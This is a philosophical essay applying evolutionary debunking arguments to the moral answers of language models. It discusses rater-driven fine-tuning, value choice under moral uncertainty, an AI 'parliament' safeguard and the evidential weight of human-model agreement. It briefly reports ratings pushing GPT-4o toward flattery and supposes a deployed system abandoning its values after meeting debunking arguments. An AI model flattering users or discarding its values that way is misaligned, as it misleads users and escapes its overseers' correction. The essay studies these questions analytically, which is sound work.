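Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, thinks that debunkers have focused on selection when they should have focused on descent. Whales have horizontal tail flukes, while fish have vertical tail fins. Both work in the sea, and whales have theirs only because they descend from land mammals that ran by bending their spines up and down. Mogensen argues that our moral outlook may also reflect accidents of descent, and that this can undermine it even though debunking arguments based on selection's indifference to truth fail. Darwin's bees illustrate this worry. Their society works, and if our ancestors had lived as theirs did, we might now share their conscience.

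### The same argument applied to machines

A parallel argument about a language model is easy to construct:

1. Fine-tuning makes a model's answers to moral questions more likely if raters approve of them.
2. Raters can approve of an answer for reasons that have nothing to do with its truth, for instance because it is polite, familiar or flattering.
3. The model learned the rest of what it can say about morality from human writing, and it has no way to check moral claims that doesn't lead back to people.
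4. If an answer comes from a process that has nothing to do with its truth, and nothing else supports it, the answer gives us no reason to believe what it states.

If the premises are true, an assistant's statement that defrauding pensioners is wrong gives us no reason to believe that it is. The argument doesn't assume that the assistant has beliefs, just as we can doubt a thermometer's readings without assuming that it has any. It also has better historical evidence than the human version. Nobody observed natural selection acting on early humans, but developers have records of what they rewarded, and OpenAI saw users' ratings push GPT-4o towards flattery.

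Developers could retrain a model with a different reward, whereas biologists can't rerun human evolution. If developers rewarded the model for defending scams that charge a fee to release a nonexistent prize, it would probably learn to defend them, although fraud would be as wrong as before. This wouldn't prove that the model's original moral answers were independent of moral truth, because a child brought up by swindlers might defend the scams too, and we don't conclude that nobody can learn right from wrong from their parents. It matters more whether the actual teachers knew right from wrong than whether other teachers would have taught something different.

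The comparison with evolution fails here because raters, unlike natural selection, can aim at moral truth. A developer can ask raters to consider the victims, let them discuss difficult cases, and tell them to mark down flattery. In Koon's terms, a box that engineers designed to detect something is more trustworthy than a discarded metronome. So the premise that raters' approval is unrelated to moral truth may be false for carefully trained models.

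Raters use their own moral judgement to decide which answers deserve approval, so a model trained on their approval can pick up their errors. If an engineer calibrates a new thermometer against an old one that reads two degrees too high, the new one will also read two degrees too high, however careful she is. Street and Joyce claim that all human moral judgement may be off in this way. Raters' good intentions therefore can't make the model's answers trustworthy unless human moral judgements withstand Street and Joyce's argument. If they do, the model's answers can have the same support as those judgements, but they lose some of it whenever raters approve of something they wouldn't endorse on reflection.

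A model could perhaps detect moral inconsistencies that its raters miss. Developers can train it to reason on mathematical problems, where a program can check the answers without relying on anyone's moral opinions. If this skill carried over to moral questions, the model might detect that raters condemned a fraud against neighbours but excused the same fraud against foreigners. This would be a modest version of Shafer-Landau's landmark. Condemning both frauds or excusing both would remove the inconsistency, but skill at mathematics gives no reason to choose one over the other.

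### Which values to give an AI system

These doubts matter in practice because developers have to train AI systems towards some values. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) ask how debunking arguments affect this choice. A developer might aim for whatever people prefer, the result of a procedure such as a referendum, a specific moral goal such as benefiting all sentient beings, or whatever the true moral theory recommends.

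None of these aims avoids the problem. People may want an AI system to take account of the best evidence, including evidence about where their values came from. A referendum needs rules about who may vote, and if people exclude digital minds only because of a prejudice that evolved for other reasons, the exclusion loses its justification. Aiming at "the true moral theory" doesn't require anyone to know which theory that is, but choosing this aim over the others is still a value judgement. An argument that undermined every value judgement would undermine this one too and leave the developer with nothing to aim at.

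Dale and Saad consider such sweeping arguments the least plausible. Narrower arguments target particular values, such as the desire for retribution or the belief that human interests count for more than those of other animals. These arguments may matter even to someone who doubts that they succeed, because they can change how confident she should be in those values.

Suppose a developer is 70% confident that only people's welfare matters and 30% confident that animals' welfare matters equally. An AI system has to advise on a farming policy that would benefit people by 10 units and harm animals by 30. The policy's value is 10 if only people matter and −20 if animals matter too, so its expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and the system should recommend it. If an argument about the evolutionary origins of favouring our own species lowers the developer's confidence that only people matter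 to 55%, the expected value becomes 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 20 = −3.5, and the system should advise against it. A developer who follows the theory she finds most likely would recommend the policy in both cases. Dale and Saad discuss both rules and note difficulties with each. For example, the expected value calculation assumes that we can measure value in the same units under both theories.

Capable AI systems may also come across debunking arguments. If developers train a system to take these arguments seriously, it may apply them to its own values, since it will know that those values came from people, who are products of natural selection. If developers keep the arguments out of training, the system may first meet them after deployment and change its values then. Dale and Saad think it is safer for a system to respond too little to such arguments than too much, since people can correct a system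 that has kept a mistaken value but may not survive one that has stopped valuing human life.

Their tentative proposal is a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. They imagine three instances of GPT-4, fine-tuned to respond as a utilitarian, a believer in strict duties and a defender of common sense. As a test, researchers could show them fabricated evidence that the belief that premature death is bad has an evolutionary origin that undermines it, and then ask them to vote on whether to kill someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget. One vote against would be enough to prevent it. The idea depends on different members falling for different bad arguments. Three versions of one model share almost everything they learned in pretraining, so they could easily make the same mistake.

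### Agreement between people and machines

If an assistant agrees with the shopkeeper that cheating strangers is wrong, should she be more confident? Probability theory gives a clear answer once we know how each of them came to the judgement. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. When a witness assents to the claim,

new odds = old odds × P(assent if true)/P(assent if false)

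Suppose a claim has a probability of 0.5, or odds of 1. A witness endorses 80% of true claims of this kind and 40% of false ones. Her endorsement is twice as likely if the claim is true, so it doubles the odds to 2 and raises the probability to about 0.67. If a second witness is just as good and judges independently, his endorsement doubles the odds again, to 4, and raises the probability to 0.8. If he merely copies her, then once she endorses the claim he will too, whether or not it is true, so his endorsement adds nothing and the probability stays at 0.67. A million copies of one assistant likewise provide no more evidence than a single copy.

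Most models probably fall between copying and judging independently. Suppose the second witness copies half the time and otherwise judges for himself with the same accuracy as before. If the first witness has assented, the second will assent with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 if it is false. His assent multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.7, which raises the probability only to 0.72.

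If he dissents, he can't have been copying. His dissent therefore counts as much as a fully independent witness's would, and lowers the probability from 0.67 to 0.4. So a model's disagreement with the people it learned morality from can be more informative than its agreement. But the calculation assumes that his dissent reflects judgement, and a model may dissent because of a quirk of training, such as the tendency to answer "no" that Vanessa Cheung and her colleagues found.

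Two groups' moral judgments are not independent just because neither group copied the other. Robots that had never encountered human writing might come to condemn cheats because they had evolved in a world where reciprocity was advantageous. Their agreement with us might show only that reciprocity is advantageous in both worlds. To treat it as evidence that cheating is wrong, we would need a reason to think that what is advantageous and what is right tend to coincide. Enoch needed the same kind of premise.

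The figures of 80% and 40% are also hard to establish. We can measure how often a witness is right about the weather, but to measure how often she is right about morality we would need a list of moral truths. A debunker will say that evolved judgements are equally likely whether or not they are true. If so, each witness multiplies the odds by 1, and the probability stays at 0.5 however many independent witnesses agree. Agreement can strengthen moral evidence we already have, but it can't reassure someone who doubts that we have any.

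An assistant can still help the shopkeeper by giving her an argument. It might point out that she would be angry if a shopkeeper abroad kept her change, or that the tourist has less money than she supposed. She can check both points herself, so it doesn't matter whether the assistant copied them, worked them out or produced them by accident.

### What to say to the bee

A realist can explain away some of the difference between the bee's morality and ours. If a colony would starve unless it got rid of its males, killing them might be right for anyone in that position, just as rationing is right in a siege but pointless when food is plentiful. But if the bee insists that we too ought to kill our brothers, living as we do, one of us is mistaken. The realist then needs a reason to think the bee is the mistaken one, and she can't just appeal to the conscience her own history gave her. She would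 have the same problem with an AI system that rejected some human moral belief. If its developers could trace the disagreement to a reward for expressing it, she could dismiss it. If they couldn't, and the system reasoned well about other things, she should probably become a little less confident in the human belief.

Constructivists, including Street, think that moral truths follow from the attitudes of whoever is judging, by some procedure such as careful reflection. A bee with different attitudes could then have different duties, and we could both be right. On this view, our attitudes don't have to match independent moral truths by coincidence, much as nobody worries that evolution might have misled us about etiquette. But constructivists can't say that the bee has overlooked a truth that binds her whatever her attitudes. If a model has no evaluative attitudes of its own, they should treat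 its moral answers as reports of what follows from ours. Such reports could be very useful, since a model might work out the consequences of the shopkeeper's values more thoroughly than she does.

Evolution can still matter to a constructivist. Dale and Saad give the example of someone who thinks wasting food is always wrong but would give up this belief if she knew all the facts, including its origin. On a simple constructivist view, her belief is mistaken by her own standards. Shafer-Landau adds that the preference for constructivism, or for one procedure over another, may also have a suspicious history.

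Error theorists think that moral judgements try to describe facts that don't exist. On this view, the bee and the shopkeeper are both wrong about duty, and a model that agrees with the shopkeeper has picked up her mistake. Koon suggests taking seriously the idea that morality is an illusion that natural selection gave us because it made our ancestors cooperate. Joyce, who also rejects moral facts, recommends keeping moral language as a useful fiction. An error theorist can still want AI systems to refuse to write fraudulent letters, because she cares about the pensioners or benefits from living among honest people. But she wouldn't say that a system that wrote the letters had missed a moral fact.

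### When behaviour is the same

Shafer-Landau imagines someone who claims that there are exactly 5,422,000,000,000 fish in the sea. You then learn that he assumed the number of fish was the same as the American trade deficit in dollars. His claim now gives you no evidence about the number of fish, although you still don't know what the number is. A marine biologist who gave the same figure after years of surveys would deserve some trust. How they arrived at the number would be irrelevant if you only wanted to predict what each of them would say when asked about fish.

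Two assistants could differ in the same way. Suppose both refuse to write the pensioners' letter however anyone words the request, and they give the same answers to every other moral question. The first learned its answers from ratings by people who had considered the victims and argued about the difficult cases, and the second from a count of which answers were most popular. Because their answers are the same, knowing how they learned them wouldn't help anyone predict what either assistant will do. But if the shopkeeper already knows what most people think, she can learn nothing more about what is right from the second assistant's answers, though she might from the first's.

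Developers can often predict a model's conduct without knowing its origins, by putting it in many situations and recording what it does. They can't test its moral accuracy this way unless they already know the right answers. People hardly need the model's opinion on questions they are confident about, as with the pensioners' letter, and are more likely to want it on questions such as how much we owe to animals or to people who will live centuries from now. Because they are unsure of the answers to those questions, they can't use them to check the model's opinions, and have to rely on its arguments and on what they know about where its opinions came from.
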